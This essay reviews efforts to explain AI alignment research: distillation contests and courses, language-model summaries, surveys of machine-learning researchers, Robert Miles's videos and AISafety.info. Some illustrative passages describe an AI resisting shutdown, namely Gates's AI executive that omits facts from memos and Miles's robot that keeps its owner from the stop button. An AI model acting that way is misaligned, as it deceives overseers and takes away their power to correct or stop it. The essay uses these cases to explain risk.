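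If that is typical, a researcher who leaves the explaining to a distiller loses a chance to find mistakes, and a distiller who finds them may lack the standing to correct them. A mathematician in the discussion compared an area of geometry where authors have to explain themselves thoroughly with one where incomplete explanations are normal. The second area sometimes moves faster, but it accumulates gaps in its foundations that later cause a lot of trouble, and some of the critical points turn out to be hidden in details nobody wrote down. The mathematician conceded that this is mainly about rigour, which often accompanies clear explanation but isn't the same thing.

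The objection is stronger against adjuncts than against independent distillers, who start from work that researchers have already written up. Even an adjunct may help expose errors, since a researcher has to answer the adjunct's questions. Wentworth expected adjuncts to improve the research in roughly this way, by supplying examples and intuitions while it was under way.

Another group of readers disliked the word "distillation". In chemistry, distilling removes the excess and leaves something concentrated, but a dense proof is already concentrated, and people often need it expanded with more examples, more diagrams, and the same point made from several angles. One researcher proposed "dilution" as a better description, saying that their own explanations could often give the core of an idea in a few sentences but then required readers to take steps that were too large.

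The distinction matters because summaries and distillations help different people. A specialist with 30 new papers needs short summaries like those in Shah's newsletter, while a capable newcomer who can't follow one important paper needs a longer explanation of it. Wentworth was asking mostly for longer explanations, but someone who answers a call for "distillers" may reasonably write a summary. One suggestion in the discussion was to sit with someone from the intended audience as they read a draft and think aloud, and to note where they get lost, which would quickly expose the mismatch.

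Another worry was that distilling could hurt the writer's reputation. One commenter had rewritten a textbook chapter on the biology of ageing in livelier language, crediting the author, and asked academics on Reddit about publishing it. Several called the plan plagiarism, and some said it showed that the commenter was unfit for graduate school. Another commenter thought most academics would be flattered by a rewrite that named its source in the first line. The critics on Reddit may have been unusually strict, and some at first thought the rewrite was meant for a journal. Still, Wentworth hoped that newcomers would use distillations to show their ability, which only works if readers accept them as evidence of it.

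### Contests and courses

The first organised response came within weeks, when the effective altruism group at UC Berkeley opened a distillation contest to students at any university, with a deadline of 20 May 2022. Entrants chose a paper or post on alignment, ideally from a recommended list, explained it more clearly and added a new example or application. The group wanted to recruit computer science students and let them test whether the field suited them. The contest's organiser described useful distillations as a potential further benefit.

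The contest drew 48 separate submissions from 26 universities. Fewer than a third of the 165 people who had registered an interest entered. Five judges who worked on alignment marked the entries, with two reading each one. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility, and could add points for any exceptional quality the other criteria missed. The organisers then divided each score by the average score of the judge who gave it, so that strict and lenient judges counted equally.

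Both judges rated 19 of the entries above average. The contest awarded 17 prizes, ranging from $250 to $2,500 and totaling $9,000. Adam Khoja of Berkeley won with an explanation of a Wentworth post on "selection theorems", which concern the kinds of agent that selection pressures such as evolution or training tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with a piece on adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it.

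The contest took its organisers and helpers about 130 to 150 hours, including judging and advertising. That is around three hours and $190 per submission, which is low if many of the texts were good enough for researchers to use. The judges' scores don't show whether they were, because the scores only rank the entries against each other. Nobody tested whether readers understood the originals better after reading the entries.

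The organiser judged the contest mainly by the people it found. Most of the five entrants from Berkeley had never been involved with the group. Some newcomers later joined its reading groups or social events, and people running other programmes asked for the winners' details. Wentworth thought the winning entrant was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. These signs are encouraging, but the organiser reported them in July 2022, two months after the deadline, which was too early to know whether anyone had changed career. The students who entered were also already interested enough to write an essay on alignment, and some of them would probably have found the field without the contest.

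A course followed in September. Hallgren's *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited people who had taken an introductory alignment course, or had equivalent knowledge, to spend six weeks on distillation in groups of three or four with a facilitator. They would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful and studying how successful researchers write, three weeks understanding and explaining a piece of research, and the last week reviewing whether their ideas about good distillation had held up. The organisers wanted three to five groups for the trial, or 9 to 20 people. Wentworth had advised them to rebuild an earlier version of the course from scratch.

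This course came closer to what Wentworth had asked for, because it tried to develop a skill over several weeks. But one applicant described distillation as "my Plan B if research engineering doesn't work out", which fits Olah and Carter's complaint that distillers have no career path. The same applicant thought the course began with too much theory and that people would learn faster by writing something in the first week and getting feedback on it.

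At least one contest winner seems to have continued for a while. Callum McDougall, who helped Jonas Hallgren lead the practicum, has nearly the same name as a student from Cambridge who won $500 in the contest. SERI MATS also had some participants write distillations, and AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI alignment, ran a distillation hackathon with prizes and consideration for future fellowships.

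Posts that link back to *Call For Distillers* varied widely in readers' votes on LessWrong. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated account of a mathematical framework, received 174 points, while a distillation of one of Hubinger's ideas, written for SERI MATS, received 15. Votes measure approval and attention and are weak evidence of what readers understood, but a gap that wide suggests that a few pieces produced most of the benefit.

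A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought some of the new distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People often write an explanation to learn the subject, which is sensible for them, but most of them are beginners, so the average quality falls and readers stop trusting the label. On this account, the new distillations added to the noise that Olah and Carter had complained about.

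The reviewer also noted that Wentworth had called for people to become distillers, but that the response had mostly been individual distillations. A contest pays for one text and a course lasts six weeks, and neither gives anyone a reason to spend years becoming good at the work. A funder could have tested whether the field lacked distillers by paying a few able people to do the job full-time for two or three years. The contest's $9,000 would have covered perhaps a month or two of one such salary.

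### Language models as distillers

When Wentworth's post appeared on the EA Forum, one reader asked when language models would be able to distil research. Another, thinking of GPT-3, expected the results to be mostly entertaining. Models can now summarise a paper in seconds and answer follow-up questions. This suits readers who wanted dilution, because they can ask for the steps they are missing, whereas someone writing an explainer has to guess which steps to include.

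Accuracy is the main concern with machine summaries. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 machine summaries with the original scientific texts. They tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for machine summaries as for those written by people.

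Errors of this kind would be especially harmful in alignment. Suppose a paper reports that a training method removed deceptive answers from two small models, and the summary reads "the method removes deceptive answers". Researchers who rely on the summary instead of reading the paper would wrongly think the problem had been solved.

Developers have since replaced all of the models named here, so these error rates may be badly out of date. Newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so improvement may not remove the problem, but ten models from a short period are a poor basis for predicting the next generation. The study also did not test whether models can find the intuition behind unfamiliar mathematics, which was what Wentworth cared about most. A fair test of that would compare models with the people who would otherwise write the distillations, many of whom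 in 2022 were students attempting their first one.

The rising readability ratings that language models gave to NeurIPS abstracts suggest that a model may also misjudge what people find difficult. A distiller who does this is likely to explain the wrong parts. Follow-up questions help, but readers can ask them only if they know what they didn't understand.

In April 2025, well after chatbots had become common, Oderinwale still thought that explanations were not keeping up with research. She proposed diagrams and interactive components that authors could reuse in each other's articles, along with grants and academic credit for the people who make them. Her essay is an argument without measurements, but she rightly asks for data on how long readers spend on an explanation and how much better they understand the subject afterwards.

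Language models have probably met much of the demand for what Shah called advertisements. A researcher deciding whether to open a paper can tolerate some errors in a summary, because anyone who then reads the paper will find them. Shah's opinions are harder to replace, because subscribers could learn over the years where his judgement was sound, and he told them how his views affected what he selected.

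Models may be safest to use for explanation in the adjunct role, drafting accounts of a researcher's own results at their request. The researcher is best able to notice overstatements in the draft, so inaccuracies add some editing time but mislead nobody. If this works, the delay between rough mathematics and a published post should be much shorter than Wentworth's two months, and researchers could check that from their own notes.

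## Introductory texts tested on machine-learning researchers

The newsletter and most of the distillations served people who already cared about alignment. Machine-learning researchers who don't yet care are harder to reach, and there was little evidence about which introductions would interest them. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Collin Burns ran a pilot study to find out which introductions such researchers like. They randomly chose authors from three leading 2021 conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and about 28 people went through eight introductions as part of a longer survey.

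Three of the introductions came from machine-learning researchers writing for colleagues. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" argues that AI systems acquire qualitatively new behaviour as they grow. Sam Bowman urged people who work on language to engage with safety, and John Schulman responded to common arguments about alignment. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, wrote the essay "Of Myths and Moonshine". Another introduction was Gates's talk about how AI researchers see their own work, which drew on over 70 interviews, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022). The others were Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI systems that seek power.

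The participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The rough order was:

| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gates | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Bowman | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| Schulman | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Russell | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
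| Christiano | joint 6th | no ranking | joint 4th |
| Cotra | joint 6th | joint 6th | joint 4th |
| Carlsmith | 8th | joint 6th | 8th |

Gates and Burns combined the questions and ranked Steinhardt first, then Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, and Cotra and Carlsmith last. They left Christiano out of this ranking. Cotra's essay did better on informativeness than on agreement, so some people apparently learned from it without being persuaded.

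In written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and they wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns thought highly of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and noted that all three are popular among effective altruists. They concluded that the field needed more short technical primers, more published papers to pass on, and more lists of problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on immediately.

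A sample of about 28 people is large enough to distinguish Steinhardt's ratings from Carlsmith's, but probably not those of texts ranked next to each other. If the gap between a person's ratings of two texts varies across people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study of this size would often miss an average gap smaller than about 0.8. Everyone also received the introductions in a specified order, so reactions to Carlsmith may partly reflect what people had just read.

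The participants also knew who was conducting the survey. Gates's name appeared throughout it, one of the entries was Gates's own talk, and Gates had not yet paid them. In reply to the worry that this made participants polite, Gates said they had seemed quite happy to criticise. That is some reassurance, but participants could still infer that both researchers supported work on AI safety.

### What the ratings left out

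Steinhardt's series may have come first because it says so little about existential risk. One reader of the results pointed out that the series discusses AI risk mostly in part of the last of its four posts. An article on some other subject could have won the comparison, since none of the three questions tested whether people understood the case for worrying about AI after reading. Agreement is an especially poor measure here, because a text can score higher by claiming less.

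Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would not change what they did after reading Steinhardt's posts, but that someone who watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment is a real area of research and what its basic arguments are. Gates accepted that the introductions differed in content as well as presentation, and that nobody had data on what researchers think after each kind. Several readers wanted a question about how much each text had changed people's minds.

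This objection undermines any claim that Steinhardt's posts are the best introduction to AI risk, but the ranking still has some use. Gates's talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second on liking and informativeness, so the subject alone doesn't put researchers off. Gates wasn't an AI researcher, which counts somewhat against the suggestion that participants were rating the authors' standing. A reader proposed testing that suggestion by putting the names of respected machine-learning researchers on the unpopular texts.

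At least one reader planned to use Steinhardt and Gates as standard recommendations. Another suggested first asking people who do outreach to predict which texts would work. If they predicted the ranking correctly, the study would have taught them little. If they were badly wrong, they would have more reason to test their materials before sending them out.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

The interviews behind Gates's talk give better evidence about lasting effects. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. *Interviews*, the project's website, describes 92 of them as a random selection from NeurIPS and ICML submissions and the other five as outside recommendations. Gates later said the invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced self-selection. But few people replied, and Gates thought those who did were unusually friendly.

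Gates made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, when nobody knows how to express all of that mathematically. The second was that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. If the executive needs human approval for its plans, for example, it may leave inconvenient facts out of its memos.

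Of the 95 people with a recorded response to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. The second argument also persuaded 55 people at some point, out of 91. Those who rejected the first argument gave reasons such as:

- developers will solve these problems in the normal course of their work;
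- people have alignment problems too, and society copes;
- testing will catch faults before release;
- nobody will give a system an objective that causes this trouble;
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

These are objections to particular steps in the argument, and an explainer can't answer them just by restating the conclusion more vividly. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of alignment, so Gates was introducing many of them to the subject.

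At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said the interview had caused them to take new actions in their work. The high response rate makes it unlikely that only enthusiasts answered.

Participants weren't asked which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so the 51% who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more worried. Among people who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the sceptics may have moved towards Gates's position, and others may have found clearer reasons for rejecting it.

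The 15% figure is closer to what field-builders want, but it relies on participants judging afterwards what caused their actions. They answered only yes or no, so a new action could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. Even so, if a conversation of under an hour led a few of these 12 people to do useful research, it took little time for the result.

Researchers' stated interest in working on alignment was a poor guide to what they did later. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, but none of them later reported a new action. The 12 researchers who did report one had all either said no or given no answer. With so few people this could be a coincidence, and some of the 12 may have acted within their existing research. Even so, the result is a reason not to count expressions of interest as recruits.

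Gates later founded Arkose, which held calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. About half of the participants gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If everyone who didn't give feedback was unaffected, the share falls to about 41%. In an earlier update, Arkose said it asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so the answers are closer to predictions than to reports of what they had done.

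Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. In its last appeal, it asked for $200,000, on top of its remaining funds, to hold another 300 to 800 calls in a year, or at least $250 to $670 per call. Arkose considered it a great outcome if a call led a professor to get involved one to three months sooner. That would justify the price if the call really had that effect, but this can't be established from a form filled in after the call. Arkose also sent a form six months after each call and said that people had taken a variety of concrete steps, but it kept most of the details private. It didn't get the money and closed.

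### Field's survey

For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common into nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field then emailed about 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

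The first questions were about familiarity with eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. For the safety concepts, the following shares had never heard of them or had only heard of them:

- the alignment problem: 33%;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising systems that are more capable than people: 58%;
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation: 63%;
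- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed: 77%.

In Field's table, 63% of respondents did not know of instrumental convergence, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. The results section gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well, but the abstract describes that 21% as the share who had "heard of" it. The discussion likewise describes the 8% who knew coherent extrapolated volition well or fairly well as the share who had heard of it. The table is the better guide, and it shows a smaller gap in knowledge than the abstract does.

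Specialists often don't know one another's vocabulary. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard idea of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

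Their opinions on risk were less polarised than the public debate suggests. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth must have held both. Field nevertheless found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that we can always turn off, while the other expected it to behave like an agent with its own drives.

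### Familiarity and concern

Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

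If that were right, explaining the concepts would make sceptics more concerned. But the correlation would also appear if concern came first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who think the worry is silly stop reading early. Having friends or colleagues in AI safety could also lead people both to read about it and to worry.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of the correlation. Most of them came from a fellowship programme on AI safety, where they would have learned the vocabulary. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, against about 3.3 for everyone else. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.2, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2, even with no relationship between familiarity and concern within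 either group. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be an easy way to check this.

In Gates's interviews, people who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument than people who hadn't. About 30 researchers had never heard of alignment but accepted the argument when Gates explained it, so unfamiliarity and scepticism don't always go together. These researchers may be the best audience for an introduction.

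### The reading experiment

Field's survey also included a randomised experiment. The survey software assigned each respondent one of four readings, each meant to take under five minutes. One was from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", one from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mainly about technologies other than AI, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future. The control was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk.

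Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading, and 87 got past this part of the survey. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Ratings changed similarly whether the reading was alarming, measured or barely about the subject. Respondents judged Russell's excerpt the most favourably, though it had ranked only in the middle in the pilot, where it was compared with different texts.

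The 87 participants were split among four readings, so each reading had about 22 readers. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. If each person's answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 points between the effects of two readings. That would be a large difference for a five-minute excerpt to produce. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points would require about 225 people per reading.

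The result rules out a dramatic effect, but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile. The design may also have hidden some changes in opinion, because people who answer the same questions a few minutes apart may repeat their first answers to be consistent. Field interprets the lack of change as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, but 22 people per group is too few to show that. The result also doesn't refute the suggestion that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because a short excerpt may not have taught anyone the concepts, and the follow-up questions covered agreement and plausibility, not comprehension.

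Some readers objected to the evidence itself. One compared a forecast of rapid improvement to Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation from the number of transistors on a chip to human-level intelligence. Another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and said that trends can't predict the future. Field quotes Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach from a philosophical one. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, while those who take the philosophical approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments. Many of the complaints in both studies came from people who wanted the engineering approach, and clearer prose would not satisfy them.

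The survey at the Harvard book talk suggests that self-described experts may lower their estimate of AI existential risk after such an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 60% of attendees with little prior familiarity raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The survey had only 89 matched participants, so the experts who lowered their estimate may have been very few. Soares also co-wrote the book discussed at the event. Still, the pattern is a reason not to apply results from newcomers, or from tests on the general public, to machine-learning researchers.

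### Convincing or true

Researchers who test introductory texts have to decide what counts as success. In spring 2022 a contest offered $20,000 for paragraphs and one-liners arguing that AI risk is real and important, for audiences including machine-learning researchers. The organisers said they would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness, excluded misleading arguments, and planned to test entries on the intended audiences.

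One critic called the project epistemically awful because it paid for arguments designed to convince, in a form too short for a careful case, and offered no money for a good argument that AI risk was small. A defender replied that if the world really was in danger and saving it required political persuasion, people couldn't rely on a style of argument that had so far failed to persuade. This defence assumes the conclusion that the audience is supposed to assess, and supporters of a mistaken cause could use it just as well.

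The pilot led to a similar argument. One reader suggested starting with ideas that fit what researchers already believe and giving them time to think before introducing existential risk. Another found this frightening because the technique works equally well for false conclusions. The first reader answered that it didn't require saying anything untrue, and that they would be happy for people who doubt AI risk to use it on them. They thought it more respectful to suggest a topic than to push someone to a conclusion all at once.

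Any good explanation adapts its order, tone and examples to the audience. The gradual approach becomes less fair if the author hides the conclusion, because readers can't look for objections to a claim they haven't seen. An author can avoid this by stating the conclusion first and then building up to it from familiar ideas.

Choosing texts by how many people they convince is riskier than adapting a single text, even if every candidate is honest. In Greenwald's foreign-aid experiment, people who had seen both sides did not move towards the side they rehearsed. If the same is true of introductions to alignment, those that leave out the best objections will tend to persuade more readers than those that include them. An organisation that tests 20 introductions and keeps the most persuasive may therefore unintentionally keep the most one-sided one.

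The danger is smaller when readers can find an argument's flaws. A machine-learning researcher can check much of a technical argument in an hour, but hardly anyone can check a one-liner. One participant in the contest discussion proposed looking for short arguments that lead people to study the details. If the arguments are wrong, readers mainly waste some reading time.

A test could also measure whether readers respond to the quality of the reasoning. Researchers would write two versions of an introduction, one with a serious error in a central step, and randomly assign readers to one or the other. If the faulty version convinced just as many people, readers would be responding to something other than the quality of the argument.

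## Robert Miles's videos and what people in AI safety say brought them in

Robert Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. He began on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and later started his own channel. He also read the Alignment Newsletter aloud as a podcast. Many of his viewers are young people who enjoy technical puzzles. They know more about computers than the general public, but less about machine learning than the researchers Gates and Field studied.

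One of his subjects is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2017 Computerphile video, he imagines a robot that gets a reward for making tea. A small child is in its way, so the owner reaches for the stop button. The robot gets no reward if it is off, so it keeps the owner away from the button. If the designer then makes being switched off worth as much as the tea, the robot presses the button itself, because that is quicker than making tea. Viewers can follow the example without mathematics, and it makes much the same point as Gates's second argument to researchers.

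Other videos cover more obscure topics, such as logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a person could in principle work out, like whether a very large number is prime.

### Who paid for the videos, and why

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), which makes grants from donations to effective altruist causes, gave Miles $60,000 to make videos and help safety organisations with communication. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, liked that Miles presents alignment as a technical problem, because programmers can then see it as part of their profession. He also liked that Miles doesn't divide researchers into good and bad, asks them which ideas need better explanations, and doesn't sacrifice accuracy for views.

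Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund first supported him, and about five times that by 2020. Habryka wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to alignment in the past year had discovered it through Miles's channel, a guess that doesn't cover how many went on to careers in the field.

Habryka also saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the alignment field to grow at that time. A larger field might be harder to coordinate, make more bad ideas popular, and attract people without the background or talent to contribute much. He trusted Miles to change course if growth turned out to be bad. View counts can't help settle whether growth is harmful, because if it is, more views make the harm worse.

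Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, put the fund's total support for Miles at about $300,000 over three years. He hadn't yet heard from Miles about his costs, so he assumed $100,000 a year for ten years, which gives a cost of about three cents per viewer-minute.

### AISafety.info

Someone who misses a step in a video can't ask Miles to explain it differently. Miles also founded AISafety.info, which answers questions about existential risk from AI and responds to common objections. Readers who can't find an answer can request one, and according to the site's *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023), a paid writer would then work on it. (Stampy is the site's chatbot.) These requests are direct evidence of what readers want explained, which Wentworth's distillers had to guess.

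When a volunteer for the site who posts as brook asked which AI safety posts most needed distilling, another contributor listed whole categories of material: the plans of alignment organisations, proposals for AI policy, forecasts and the methods behind them, and what the most powerful current models do.

When AISafety.info published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft. The project had run two "distillation fellowships", each paying a small team of editors to improve and add to the answers for three months. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* lists about $100,000 in grants for writing fellowships, $54,000 of it from the Long-Term Future Fund. That is roughly $360 per published answer, though volunteers also contributed and some of the money went on drafts. The Berkeley contest cost its organisers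 less, at $190 per submission, but each submission was a single attempt, while the site's editors kept revising their answers.

The site had 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the soft launch. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, warned that this figure was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, because the team hadn't yet tried to attract visitors. The team also planned A/B tests, which randomly show visitors different versions of a page, to learn which presentation was easier to take in and share. Adding a short comprehension question to each version would turn the tests into randomised experiments on understanding, with very little extra work.

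The chatbot is for questions that the written answers don't cover. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a curated collection of AI safety articles for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to summarize. The site shows the summary with links to the sources. Readers can use these links to check the summary, which sometimes contains made-up claims.

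Few visitors seem to have used the chatbot to work through an argument. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an internal review of screen recordings from June to early August 2024, describes many visits as "fleetingly brief". Some people picked a suggested question and appeared to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, and it was almost always another suggested one.

Exceptions included a visitor who asked why a superintelligent system determined to achieve its objective wouldn't simply change the objective, and a game programmer considering a move into AI safety who asked for advice. The reviewer thought the chatbot answered such questions satisfactorily. Field-builders hope for visitors like the programmer, but a screen recording can't show what he or she did next. The review also gives no counts, so we can't tell how rare such visitors were.

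AISafety.info later ran short of money. In its appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team wrote that it had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months, and the appeal page shows $395 raised. This shows how hard it is to keep paying distillers after the first grants, but it is poor evidence that readers didn't value the site, since donors may never have seen the appeal.

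### The people who credit Miles

The best-known evidence that Miles's videos led people into AI safety comes from Abramovitch, who was collecting data for a ranking of AI safety channels. He asked roughly 50 people to name their favourite AI safety creators or the AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, which surprised Abramovitch because other channels had more views. Three people also told him that they worked in AI safety because of the videos. He had been more cautious in the original post, writing that "a few" had careers in the field "at least partially" because of Miles.

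He met about 46 of the 50 people over three days at Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. People who had watched Miles's videos and gone into other fields were unlikely to be there.

Another video creator objected that the question favoured Miles. For about eight years he had been almost the only person making talking-head videos about AI safety, so "AI safety YouTuber" nearly described him alone. The objection is a good one if the answers are used as evidence that his videos are the best. It matters less for estimating their counterfactual effect. Having few competitors may even have made that effect larger, because someone who wanted a video on alignment in 2018 had little else to watch, though they could still have read a book or a blog.

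The testimony shows that the videos can play a part in bringing someone into the field, and three people said so without a funder asking them. It doesn't show how many such people there are, or what these three would have done otherwise. In a follow-up, an interviewer could ask each of them what they were planning before they saw the videos, how they found them, and whom they already knew in AI safety. Someone who came across Miles by accident while preparing for a career in games would be stronger evidence of the videos' influence than someone whose friends at a university AI safety group recommended him.

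### What larger surveys found

The newest large survey in which people list their influences comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who makes grants there, published results from it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In 2023 the foundation asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. It gave them no list to choose from, and some named a partner or their own curiosity. The shares who named some of the common influences were:

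- university groups: 25%;
- 80,000 Hours, which offers careers advice, articles and a podcast: 20%;
- effective altruism conferences: 12%;
- the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky: 11%;
- the writing of the philosopher Will MacAskill: 5%;
- the writing of Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord: 4% each;
- the training programme SERI MATS and the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals: 2% each.

Miles isn't in the published table, which includes influences that only five people named, so probably no more than about 1% of respondents put him in their top four. Bergal still includes him among creators whose work has influenced careers. Habryka's guess of 15% could also be right, since it was about how people first heard of alignment. A video can introduce many people to a subject without being one of the four things that mattered most to those who stayed.

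The table has no category for friends or colleagues, so it can't be used to compare personal contacts with books or videos. Its categories add up to 426 mentions, which is only about a third of the total if everyone gave four answers. The rest may include many friends and teachers. University groups and conferences also work largely by introducing people to each other.

Bergal points out that the foundation found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run such programmes. It also funded many of the programmes, and respondents knew who was asking. Of the respondents, 60% named something her team was funding, and she uses this figure to argue that more people should do this work. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before many people first heard about AI risk in the news.

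Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, in 2020, had a similar tilt by design. Eli Rose, who ran it, explains that it focused on people likely to have been influenced fairly recently, because the foundation wanted to know what was working at the time. That makes sense for a grantmaker, but it leaves out people brought in by an older book or blog. The foundation also asked in several ways what had been important, and got a separate measure from each.

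The wording of a survey question can change the result a great deal. The EA Survey, which regularly surveys people involved in effective altruism, has asked where they first heard of the movement and what was important in getting them involved. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* allowed one answer to the first question and any number to the second. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, but 58.0% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. Personal contacts were the first source for 22.6% and important for 44.0%. Books, articles and blogs together were the first source for 13.1%.

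Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found a similar order among the 1,912 people who answered the first question, with 16% naming a personal contact and 13% naming 80,000 Hours. These surveys are much larger than the foundation's, but effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, so the results are only a rough guide to AI safety. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now.

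### Why the shares are hard to interpret

People may remember recent influences better than early ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was given Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He started AI safety research seven years later. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he named people who already took the subject seriously, personal grants, and the training programme MATS. He did not name the book, although his path into the field began with it. If this is common, surveys of established researchers will understate the influence of explainers and overstate that of later programmes.

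People can also overstate the role of explainers when they recall what brought them in, because a famous book is easier to name than a conversation at a party. Those who have told the story of their career many times may also have settled on a neat version of it.

Most of the nine careers that Bergal describes had several causes. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, lists a piece of online fiction, a summer camp, a university group, a careers call with 80,000 Hours, three internships and a mentor. He would have to leave some of these out if a question allowed only four answers. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, ranks his university's effective altruism group first and Ord's book *The Precipice* second. The group introduced him to AI safety, and the book convinced him that he should work on it immediately.

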